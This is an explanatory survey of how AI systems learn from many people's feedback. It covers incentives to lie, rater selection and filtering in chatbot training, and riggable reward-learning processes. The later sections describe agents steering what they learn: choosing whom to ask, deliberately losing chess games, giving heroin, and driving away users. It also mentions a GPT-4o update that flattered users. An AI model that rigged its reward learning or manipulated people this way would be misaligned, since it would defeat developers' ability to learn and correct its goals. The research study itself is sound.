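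Cleaning for 9 hours is tiring, however, and their remedy relies on this. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), explains the remedy with a *bandit game*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The options are called arms. Each person pulls arms for T rounds and receives her own reward each time. The robot sees which arms people pull but not their rewards. It then counts the arm each person pulled most often as her vote, and pulls the arm with the most votes once, for everyone.

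Suppose that 40% of people prefer arm A, 35% prefer B and 25% prefer C. The people who prefer C value A at 0, B at 0.4 and C at 0.6. If everyone votes honestly, A wins and the people who prefer C get 0 from the robot's choice. If they all vote for B instead, B wins and they get 0.4.

With one round, each of them loses 0.2 by pulling B instead of C, so lying leaves her better off. With ten rounds, each must pull B at least six times to change her vote, and she loses 1.2 by doing so, three times what she gains.

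The general condition follows from the same reasoning. Suppose no arm is worth more than C to anyone, and each person's favourite is worth at least ε more than her next-best arm. Changing her vote takes at least T/2 false pulls, which cost at least εT/2. The most she can gain is C. Honesty is therefore the best strategy whatever others do if

T > 2C/ε

In the example, C is 0.6 and ε is 0.2, so more than six rounds are enough.

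This does not contradict Gibbard's theorem, which allows people to have any preferences about outcomes. Here, the outcome includes the demonstration, and people care about their demonstrations enough to outweigh any gain from lying. The later paper by Fickinger and colleagues gives a similar condition for any way of learning from the demonstrations. A person does best to be honest if the weight she puts on her own demonstration, relative to the robot's action, exceeds the largest possible reward divided by the smallest gap between her best reward and a lower one.

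Smaller stakes still reduce the incentive to lie. With three voters, three options and a plurality vote, a voter can gain by lying for a third of the possible sets of values. If the vote is a demonstration that counts as much as the robot's action, this falls to a ninth. The researchers argue that people would have behaved better with Tay if the chatbot had learned from their work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

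The condition is hard to meet for a system that people train briefly and then use for a long time. If the robot in the bandit game repeated its choice 1,000 times, the gain from lying would be 1,000 times as large, and the same argument would require more than 6,000 rounds. People must also be able to tell options apart by a clear margin, because the required number of rounds grows without limit as the gap ε approaches zero.

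Even honest demonstrations may not reveal the best option. Suppose two people value three arms at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle arm has the highest total, but neither person ever pulls it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot carry out a person's choice of arm only if that person has not chosen it before. Since people prefer earlier rewards, they choose arms in order from best to worst. The robot learns their full rankings and then picks an arm at random, giving higher-ranked arms a better chance. With M arms, the best possible total exceeds the expected total by at most a factor that grows roughly as √(M log M). This guarantee assumes that each person's values add up to one, which again fixes the scale between people.

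### What rules that reward honesty give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when k people give feedback without having to live with it, any rule that never rewards lying can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total reward.

To see why, suppose ten people each have a different favourite reply, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else. They also all value one other reply at 0.99, so its total value is 9.9, while each favourite's total is 1. By Gibbard's theorem, a rule that gives no one a reason to lie must either let one person choose, in which case they pick their favourite, or limit the outcome to two fixed replies. If many replies could have been the shared one, the fixed pair is unlikely to include it.

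Rules that give people no reason to lie do better when people's preferences have a simpler structure. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that answers many separate questions, each with two possible replies, where a person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from each answer. Voting on each question separately then gives nobody a reason to lie. One such rule, a *random dictatorship*, answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. A single model can reproduce this rule's average effect on every person, exactly or as closely as desired, by answering with suitable probabilities.

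The drawback is that votes don't record how strongly people prefer an option. In the earlier example of students and the Pell Grant, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2 points, but a random dictatorship would mention it only 20% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from a random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large. The loss was limited in their four datasets, which covered chatbot replies, kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems.

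Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking a median instead. Their method models each person's reward as a weighted sum of features, fits the weights to that person's answers, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians consistent with the data. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three people's weights for a feature are 1, 2 and 9, the median stays at 2 even if the person with 9 claims 900.

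The method doesn't fully remove the incentive to lie, because errors in estimating the weights can let a person gain slightly by lying. The possible gain shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per person. This guarantee requires that the system can adjust every feature independently, and that each person's questions cover all the policies the system might adopt. One part of the bound on lost welfare grows as k/√n, where k is the number of people, so keeping that part constant with ten times as many people requires 100 times as many answers from each.

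Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the policy approaches the one with the highest total as the numbers of people and answers grow. Their proof relies on the median approaching the mean in a large group if the spread of people's weights is limited. Limiting the spread is not enough when the strong feelings are all on one side. For the Pell Grant, the median student loses 1 point while the mean gain is 3.2, however many students there are.

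Another approach is to pay people, or charge them, so that honesty is in their interest. In the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, each participant pays for the loss that their report causes others. Suppose the city has 60 drivers and 40 passengers, and each group reports as one participant. If the passengers' report changes the schedule from X to Z, and each driver loses $10 as a result, the passengers must pay $600, or $15 each. A passenger then loses $5 by exaggerating if Z is worth only $10 to her, but gains $15 by reporting honestly if it is worth $30.

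The payments also put everyone's values on a common monetary scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends the approach to dividing resources among people who only compare options. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also discusses *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, so it doesn't need a known correct answer. The simplest version pays for agreement, which gives someone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead aims to give honest workers more influence or payment than dishonest ones over many rounds.

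Developers can also train a neural network to act as the rule and penalise it in line with the most that anyone could gain by lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a weakness of this approach in auction design. Training has to search for profitable lies, and if it misses some, the finished rule appears to leave no incentive to lie until a participant finds them.

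## How language-model training combines feedback from many people

Chatbot developers rarely choose a rule explicitly for combining feedback from different people. Instead, their decisions about how to generate replies, hire raters, write instructions and clean up data determine how much each person's feedback counts.

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply offers comfort through the person's faith, and another gives secular advice about how healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, uses this example. Assume 60% of the chatbot's users prefer the secular reply and 40% the religious one.

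### Choosing the replies and the raters

Raters can only choose between replies that a model has written, so if the model never writes the religious reply, the 40% who prefer it cannot choose it.

Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among prepared replies to everyday requests, and had 21 language models answer the same requests. People's preferences differed widely within each country, but the models' English replies clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

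Asking a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained on the ordinary replies barely moved towards the values the researchers tried to teach, while models trained on the varied replies beat their untrained versions in about 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge supplied the preferences in this test, so the results show what a method can learn from each set of replies, not how human raters would have answered.

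Next, the developer needs raters. *HH*, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, used 115. *HelpSteer* (2023), from the chip company NVIDIA, used about 200, all based in the US. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The mix of countries varied by topic. For coding questions, 25% of raters were in the US, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. For general questions, which would include the one about grief, 85% were in the US, the UK or Canada. Training on these raters' answers assumes that they want what users elsewhere want.

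Most developers hire raters through specialist vendors. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models partly on data from labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. A passage from the later Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced by ConductAtlas, shows that the company still engages workers for "preference selection".

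### What the instructions ask for

Raters judge replies according to detailed written instructions, not just their own preferences. The developer and the vendor agree on these instructions, which outsiders seldom see. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later deleted them.

Under NVIDIA's public instructions, raters score each reply on five qualities, rank the two replies and explain the ranking in a sentence or two. They may check facts with a search engine but may not use AI tools. Those who rate code also consider whether it has enough comments.

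*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) suggests that such guidance works. Raters mentioned qualities related to the instructions, such as helpfulness and correctness, in 90.1% of their written explanations. They mentioned style in only 5.9%, and whether the reply echoed the user in 1.4%. This evidence is indirect, because a rater who knows that style should not count may be swayed by it but leave it out of the explanation.

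Instructions to raters give more weight to the preferences of people whose standards match the developer's. A religious rater who must rank replies by correctness and clarity may pick the secular reply to the grieving user, although she would rather receive the religious one herself. Raters also interpret the same instructions differently. Some people override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system, because they want to teach it a norm.

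### Designing the question to fit the learner

Developers can also influence how raters turn their wishes into answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether doing so brings people's answers closer to what a learning algorithm assumes about how they answer.

The most common assumption is that people prefer whichever behaviour collected more reward. Another is that they prefer the behaviour that reflects better decisions. Suppose our driver takes the motorway one evening, hits a jam and gets home in 40 minutes, then takes the back road another evening and gets home in 20. A rater who judges outcomes prefers the back road, while one who judges decisions prefers the motorway because it takes only 16 minutes on average. If the algorithm assumes raters follow one rule when they follow the other, it learns the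 wrong reward.

The researchers taught participants a simple delivery game with known points, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. They tried several ways of moving people towards each rule:

| Method | People per group | Moved towards judging outcomes | Moved towards judging decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show the relevant score beside each route | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the rule beforehand | 10 | Yes | Yes |
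| Teach the rule in one game, compare routes in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

"Yes" means a statistically significant change compared with a group that received no such help. In the last row, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

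Answers that fitted the assumed rule usually produced a better learned reward. But when the researchers taught people to judge by outcomes and tested them in the same game, the learned reward got worse. In a version of the game with chance events, a question meant to encourage one rule moved people significantly towards a different one, so developers cannot rely on a new wording to have only the intended effect.

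The aim was to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. The researchers could check the result because they had set the points. A chatbot developer has no such check, so if new instructions make raters agree more, the developer can't tell whether they are expressing themselves more accurately or have adopted the developer's view. The study also used small groups and no chatbots. The rules it compared mostly coincide when people judge a single reply, so the researchers expect their approach to matter more for long tasks with many steps.

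### How often raters agree

The rater records which response she prefers, often on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" for either one. Developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before fitting a reward model, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one.

Raters often disagree:

- In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time.
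- In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four possible answers. All three agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% if they had guessed.
- In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on about 25% of items.
- In *TaP* (2025), pairs of raters agreed nearly 80% of the time. The raters were three doctoral students in computer science, all native speakers of Chinese.

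These figures depend on the topic, the number of options and how similar the raters are. Researchers often report *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two raters who agree on 71.4% of two-way choices have a kappa of about (0.714 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.43. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts.

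A model trained on the labels could score above 71.4%, which the researchers who collected the reports call a practical upper bound. The three experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs, so a model that always predicted the majority would agree with a randomly chosen expert about 86% of the time.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days and chose the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases. Using repeated judgements to separate noise from stable differences in taste, as described earlier, would require measuring people's agreement with others and with themselves on the same items. The researchers dealt with the noise by testing their models only on strong preferences, which excludes the judgements of people who care only a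 little.

### Cleaning away the minority

NVIDIA collects three to five judgements per pair, keeps the three that agree most and discards the pair if even those are far apart. Suppose that five people compare the replies to the grieving user on a scale from −3 (the secular reply is much better) to 3 (the religious reply is much better), and answer −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The average of all five is 0, a tie. The filter drops the 2 and the 3, and the average of the remaining three rounds to −2, so the recorded preference is that the secular reply is clearly better.

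Wang and colleagues reason that a large disagreement means that a task is too subjective or that someone missed something important. This is often a sensible assumption for a coding question, but for a question about grief it treats raters from a religious minority as careless. After filtering, the dataset had a kappa of 0.89. This variant of kappa penalises large disagreements more, and it was calculated only on the judgements that remained, so it is a poor measure of how much the raters originally agreed.

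Asking people to pick a single best reply can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two replies had majority support. For example, replies giving 1957 and 1963 as the year of the country's independence could both be acceptable, since Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963.

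The 79% is weak evidence that different communities accept different replies. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if each person had accepted each reply at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The stronger evidence for differences between communities comes from the participants' written reasons.

### Datasets that keep the rater's identity

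The comparison then usually enters a dataset without the rater's identity, and training treats all raters as interchangeable. Several public datasets keep this information:

| Dataset | Comparisons | People | Countries | Keeps identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | – | No |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 75 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 5 | Yes |
| PLURAL | About 500,000 (synthetic) | 2,000 | 20 | Yes |

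HH does not record which groups its raters belonged to. Researchers therefore sometimes use it as a comparison case in which preferences are relatively uniform, as *MixDPO* (2026) does, but the missing information does not show that the raters agreed.

PRISM records each participant's background and values, but over 40% of its participants are from the US or the UK (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026, *PLURAL*). In both HH and PRISM, only one person judges each prompt, so the data can't be used to measure how opinions on it differ. Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. Its median rater made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, so it is better suited to learning individual preferences.

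PLURAL starts from survey answers that 2,000 people in 20 countries gave about their values. Language models turned these answers into imagined requests, each with a reply the person would probably prefer and one they would not. No person made these comparisons, but the data still carry information about the people surveyed. A classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic replies, compared with 20% for guessing.

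Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of five countries. This reduced the gap between a model's values and those measured in the country by up to 27.7% relative to strong alternatives. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' replies more typical of their country. They were not asked which replies they agreed with, and they saw prompts chosen to make the differences large. Each national model still fits one set of preferences to people who disagree, so the minority problem remains within each country.

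### From scores to a new chatbot

With a 60–40 split, the fitted reward model again puts the majority's reply, here the secular one, 0.405 ahead. The chatbot then trains to get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of this training:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(w × score)

Here w sets how strongly the training favours high scores. (It is unrelated to β, the reliability of a person's choices.) Suppose the chatbot starts by giving each reply half the time. After training with w set to 1, it gives the secular reply 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. This rises to 88% if w is 5 and 98% if w is 10, although the score gap between the replies is the same in every case. With strong training, the 40% of people who wanted the religious reply therefore hardly ever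 get it.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. Agarwal and colleagues used it for their national models.

### Written principles and AI graders

A language model can also rate replies in place of a person. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses these principles to critique and revise its own replies during training, so the company does not rely solely on human feedback. According to Anthropic, Claude also uses the document to rank possible replies, and these rankings can be used to train later versions.

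Grading by written principles gives more weight to the people who wrote the principles and to whoever shaped how the grader interprets them. Halpern and colleagues observe that disagreement remains. Somebody has to combine different people's principles into one document, and the grader has to resolve conflicts between them. A principle such as "be sensitive to the user's beliefs" does not settle what to tell a grieving person whose beliefs are unknown.

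AI graders agree with one another more than people do, and in *TaP* they agreed over 90% of the time. This is not evidence that they are right, since graders with the same bias would also agree. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own replies. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, an AI judge matched the human verdict closely on items where all five people agreed, and did worse the more the people disagreed. AI graders are thus least reliable as substitutes for people on questions where the answer depends most on which people a developer asks. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know how much of the data for leading models comes from people rather than AI.

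### Feedback from users

Users are another source of feedback. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures and train on the user's choice. Some companies use these signals only to compare models, while others also train on them.

Users know what they wanted better than a hired rater does, but they choose whether to rate replies. If every rating counts equally, someone who rates 50 replies has 50 times the influence of someone who rates one, and people who never rate any have none. Training on these ratings also rewards approval in the moment, which may not reflect what is good for the user. Flattery can win that approval, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

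If the developer records who gave which feedback, it can fit a model to each person or group instead of averaging over everyone. It must then decide how to divide its effort among them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) makes this choice explicit by using stated priorities for users' welfare to select which kinds of users to ask, and about what, within a fixed budget for human feedback. Personalisation would let the religious user and the secular user each get the reply they prefer. But it assumes that a person's past choices are a good guide to what they want now, and it makes each person the main source of evidence about how the chatbot should treat them.

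### New comparisons on the new model's replies

Training usually takes more than one round. Developers prefer to collect new comparisons on replies from the current model or a closely related one, because a reward model is reliable only for replies like those that people have judged. Lambert cites 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

Each round on its own is two-stage learning, but together the rounds amount to online learning, because the chatbot from one round writes the replies that people judge in the next. A rater's choice can also affect what she sees later in the same conversation. In PRISM, the model that wrote the reply a person preferred in the first turn also wrote all the options in later turns.

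The effect on the grief question can be large. At first, the chatbot gives each reply half the time, so half of all random pairs contain one reply of each kind. After a round of training with w = 10, only about 3% do. In the other 97%, raters mostly compare two secular replies, so their answers help refine the secular reply. Raters who would prefer the religious reply seldom get the chance to show it, and if opinion shifts in its favour, the new data will barely reflect the change.

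Asking the current chatbot for deliberately varied replies, as Zhang and colleagues did, would bring the religious reply back into the comparisons. But raters would then spend part of their time on replies that the chatbot would almost never give, and developers collect new rounds of data to avoid such replies.

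## Learning processes that the agent can steer

A chatbot that writes the replies people compare affects what its developers learn, even if its training gives it no reason to do so. An agent that plans ahead could choose its actions to influence what its developers learn. Armstrong and colleagues worked out when doing so would benefit the agent.

In their model, an agent takes a fixed number of actions and observes something after each one. The complete record is a *history*. A *learning process* is any rule that takes a history and gives each possible reward function a probability. The agent's score is the reward that the learned function assigns to the history, so a policy π is worth

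V(π) = Σ P(h|π) Σ P(R|h) R(h)

where the first sum runs over histories h and the second over reward functions R. The policy affects which histories are likely. Through the history, it affects how well the agent does by a given reward function, and also which reward function applies. The agent can therefore raise V by doing a task well or by ending up with an easier task.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the average reward function the process produces, and *unriggable* otherwise. If a process is equally likely to produce either of two reward functions, the average is half of one plus half of the other. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on which world the agent is in, and the agent's observations just help it work out which world that is.

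### The child who asks one parent

The child who asks one parent which career to aim for can be in any of these situations, depending on what the child believes about the parents beforehand. The child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

Suppose first that the parents agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which. Both say "banker" or both say "doctor", with equal probability. Either parent's answer reveals which of the two worlds the child lives in, so the choice of parent makes no difference and the process is uninfluenceable.

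Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent determines the career. The child can't be learning a fact about that world, because the two answers would imply contradictory facts. If the mother says "banker", the child becomes certain of banking without knowing the father's answer, so banking must be the right career even in the world where he would say "doctor". By the same reasoning, if the father says "doctor", medicine must be the right career in that same world.

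Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking her leads to a reward of 10 and asking him leads to a reward of 1, so the child asks her. Both parents answer honestly and the child follows the rule exactly, but the child has still chosen the reward function by choosing whom to ask.

| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
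| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each 50–50 | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

The process can be riggable even if the parents' answers are independent, for example if the mother says "banker" 70% of the time and the father says it 30% of the time.

In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey suggests an analogy with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a drug with no effect on average, which may still help some patients and harm others, while an uninfluenceable process is like a drug with no effect on anyone.

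### Paying for a convenient answer

Suppose that asking the mother costs 2, whichever career the child ends up with. These are the possible totals:

| | Under the banker reward | Under the doctor reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the mother | 8 | −1 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 2 higher than asking the mother under both rewards. But the child knows that asking the mother leads to the banker reward and asking the father leads to the doctor reward. The child therefore compares 8 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother.

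Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They proved that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also proved that, for any riggable process, one can replace the reward functions, without changing how actions, answers and outcomes are linked, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore cause no visible trouble with one set of candidate rewards and a great deal with another.

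A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes a worse case, in which an agent can either give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward of 5 for giving the drug and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a reward of −1 for giving the drug and 1 for asking. Asking is better by 2 under both reward functions. The agent gives the heroin anyway, because giving it earns 5 under the reward function the agent would then learn, while asking earns only 1 under the one it would learn by asking.

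### Reversing a goal without shifting the average

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess, with a coin flip deciding which side it plays. Normally, its reward is 1 if its own side wins and 0 otherwise. Before the flip, it can take an action that swaps the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded for a white victory when it plays black and for a black victory when it plays white.

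The swap leaves a 50% chance of each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win 30% of its games against a strong opponent (ignoring draws), swapping raises its expected reward from 0.3 to nearly 1. The agent can gain this way because the definition of unriggable covers how often each reward function comes out, not the circumstances in which it does.

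Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues proved a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart gives the agent the same observations with the same probabilities, and the same average reward function after every history. For the child with independent parents, the counterpart assigns these rewards:

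| World | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Both parents say "banker" | 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor |
| Both parents say "doctor" | 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker |
| The parents disagree | 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree. The average of the first and third rows is the banker reward, as before. The other answers work the same way.

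This theorem offers limited protection, because the counterpart has the same optimal behaviour as the original. An agent with the uninfluenceable counterpart of the chess process also deliberately loses its games. The worlds in that counterpart include some where the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent swapped the rewards. An agent with an uninfluenceable process is therefore learning some fact, but it may not be a fact that anyone cares about.

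A process that is unriggable but influenceable is also unstable, because new information can make it riggable. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), the child, who is a robot in that paper, finds a parent's diary before asking. Suppose the diary raises the chance that the mother will say "banker" to 90%, while the father's chance stays at 50%. Asking her is now worth 9.1 on average and asking him 5.5, so the child can rig the process by choosing to ask her. In a second version, a ghost possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives its own opinion. Both answers come from the ghost, so finding its diary changes what to expect from each parent equally, and the process stays unriggable.

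### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. They imagine telling an agent to maximise a reward that someone writes down and puts in an envelope. If the envelope was sealed an hour ago, the agent cannot affect its contents. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. The process becomes uninfluenceable again if the instruction refers to the reward that people would have written in an hour had they never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note gives no information about what people would have written.

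The general method is to pick a default policy and define the correct reward as the one the process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy. If the default is to ask the mother, the correct reward is the one she would name. The child may also ask the father, but only as evidence about her answer.

An algebraic alternative adds a correction to the learned reward after each action, which cancels the action's average effect on that reward. If asking the mother is the default and the child knows that the parents disagree, the correction turns the father's answer of "doctor" into "banker". This makes the process unriggable, but the chess example shows that an unriggable process can still be manipulated.

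The researchers compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one in a simulated grid of 12 squares. The money lies one step north of the start and is worth 10 under the banker reward. The stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 under the doctor reward. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step costs 0.1. An agent that asks nobody keeps an even mixture of the two rewards. The counterfactual agent's default is to walk to the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as correct.

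| What the agent expects | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward as it learned it | Its correct reward | The counterfactual agent's correct reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
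| The parents agree | Asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent can predict the mother's answer but has to walk over and hear it before it counts, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, asking either parent would commit the ordinary agent to the doctor reward, so it avoids asking and collects half of the banker reward. The third row shows that an influenceable process can cause problems even when rigging is impossible. The father is closer, so the agent asks him, and half the time his answer differs from the mother's.

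These results illustrate the definitions in a tiny world and don't show that larger systems behave this way. The counterfactual agent's advantage in the third row depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as right.

Using the method outside a grid would require predicting what people would have said in a situation that never happened. The method also ties the agent to the answers people would have given by default. If the mother would have answered without knowing that the local hospital is closing, the method still treats that answer as correct, even if she changes her mind when the agent mentions the closure.

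### Choosing whom to ask

These definitions may seem to rule out looking for someone who knows the answer to a question. People do this, and an agent that learns from many people presumably should too. Researchers have built agents that do.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), an agent recommends conferences to a doctoral student without knowing which kinds of paper are useful to her. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. One professor answers at random, one is barely better than random, and one is almost always right. The agent plans when to ask and whom. Over 1,000 simulated days, it earned more reward on average than agents that gathered answers for a fixed period and then stopped. When the professor was picked at random, the agent typically failed to find the best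 conference.

The most accurate professor isn't always the best one to ask. Suppose benchmark papers are worth 5 to the student, and applied papers are worth either 8 or 6, with equal probability. A professor who never errs always picks the applied paper, so the answer doesn't help the agent tell whether it is worth 8 or 6. A professor with a reliability β of 0.5 picks the applied paper 82% of the time if it is worth 8, and 62% of the time if it is worth 6. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) built a method that uses such mistakes. They proved that with unlimited random questions, the agent's belief converges on the true reward, as long as every teacher's reliability is finite and above zero.

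Choosing a professor in this way does not rig the learning process, because the choice affects how much the agent learns but can't push its average belief in a direction the agent prefers. If the fallible professor picks the applied paper, the agent's belief that this paper is worth 8 rises from 50% to 57%. If the professor picks the benchmark paper, the belief falls to 33%. The professor picks the applied paper 72% of the time, so the average belief afterwards is still 50%. With the infallible professor, the belief is certain to stay at 50%.

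The definitions therefore distinguish choosing people for how informative their answers are from choosing them for what they will say. One can test a process by comparing the agent's present belief with the average of the beliefs it might hold after asking. If the two are equal for everyone it could ask, the choice of whom to ask is harmless. If they differ for someone, the agent can predict which way that person's answer will move its belief on average, so it is not learning from the answer.

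Both teacher-selection methods pass this test because they assume that all the teachers want the same thing and that the agent knows how reliable each of them is. Freedman and colleagues leave teachers with different values out of their study. Without these assumptions, the same choice can become rigging:

- Raters may want different things, as with the secular and religious replies to the grieving user. If an agent adopts the preference of whichever raters it asks, and writes secular replies more easily, it gains by asking secular raters.
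- The rule that updates the reward may misjudge a rater. Suppose it treats all raters as equally reliable, but the agent has enough data to predict that one of them always picks the longer reply. The agent then gains by asking that rater whenever long replies are easy to write.

Developers can prevent the first problem by deciding in advance how much each group counts. If the reward is 0.6 times the secular group's reward plus 0.4 times the religious group's, asking another secular rater only makes the estimate of the secular group's reward more precise. Developers also need to record who gave each answer.

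Taking care over whom to believe can make a learning process riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent has to find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The process is uninfluenceable if the agent asks a guard at random and acts on the answer, although the answer may be wrong. It is riggable if the agent first identifies the truthful guard and acts only on that guard's answer. Suppose the agent is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful and will say "cake", but "death" is easier to provide. The agent can stop its enquiries just before it becomes certain, or force the guard to say "death". It has neither option when the reward is defined as what the truthful guard would have said if asked immediately.

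### Choosing whom to keep and what to show them

An agent can also affect which people remain for it to learn from. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

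That system has a fixed goal, but the same thing can happen with a learned one. Suppose a chatbot serves 100 people. It can satisfy 60 of them at 9 out of 10 but the other 40 only at 4, so the average is 7. If the 40 leave, the average rises to 9, although the total falls from 700 to 540. A process that learns its reward from whoever still uses the service is riggable, because the agent can affect who that is. Developers could fix the list of people in advance and keep counting those who leave, but they would then have to estimate what those people want without their feedback.

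An agent may have an opportunity like this and never use it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if training would lead the system to find it. One way to keep an incentive from being revealed is to train only for immediate reward. They tested this in a game where one action gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. Systems trained only for immediate reward took the half point, as intended. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Many systems now gave up the half point to avoid the later loss, although the reward had not changed.

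In a simulated news service, population-based training made both the mix of users and their interests change faster. The service typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. Users' loyalty and interests respond to what they see by design in this simulation, so some change was expected, and the evidence is that the training method speeds it up. Moving each system between copies of the environment, so that it does not benefit from changes it has made, nearly removed the problem in the simple game but did not work well in the news service.

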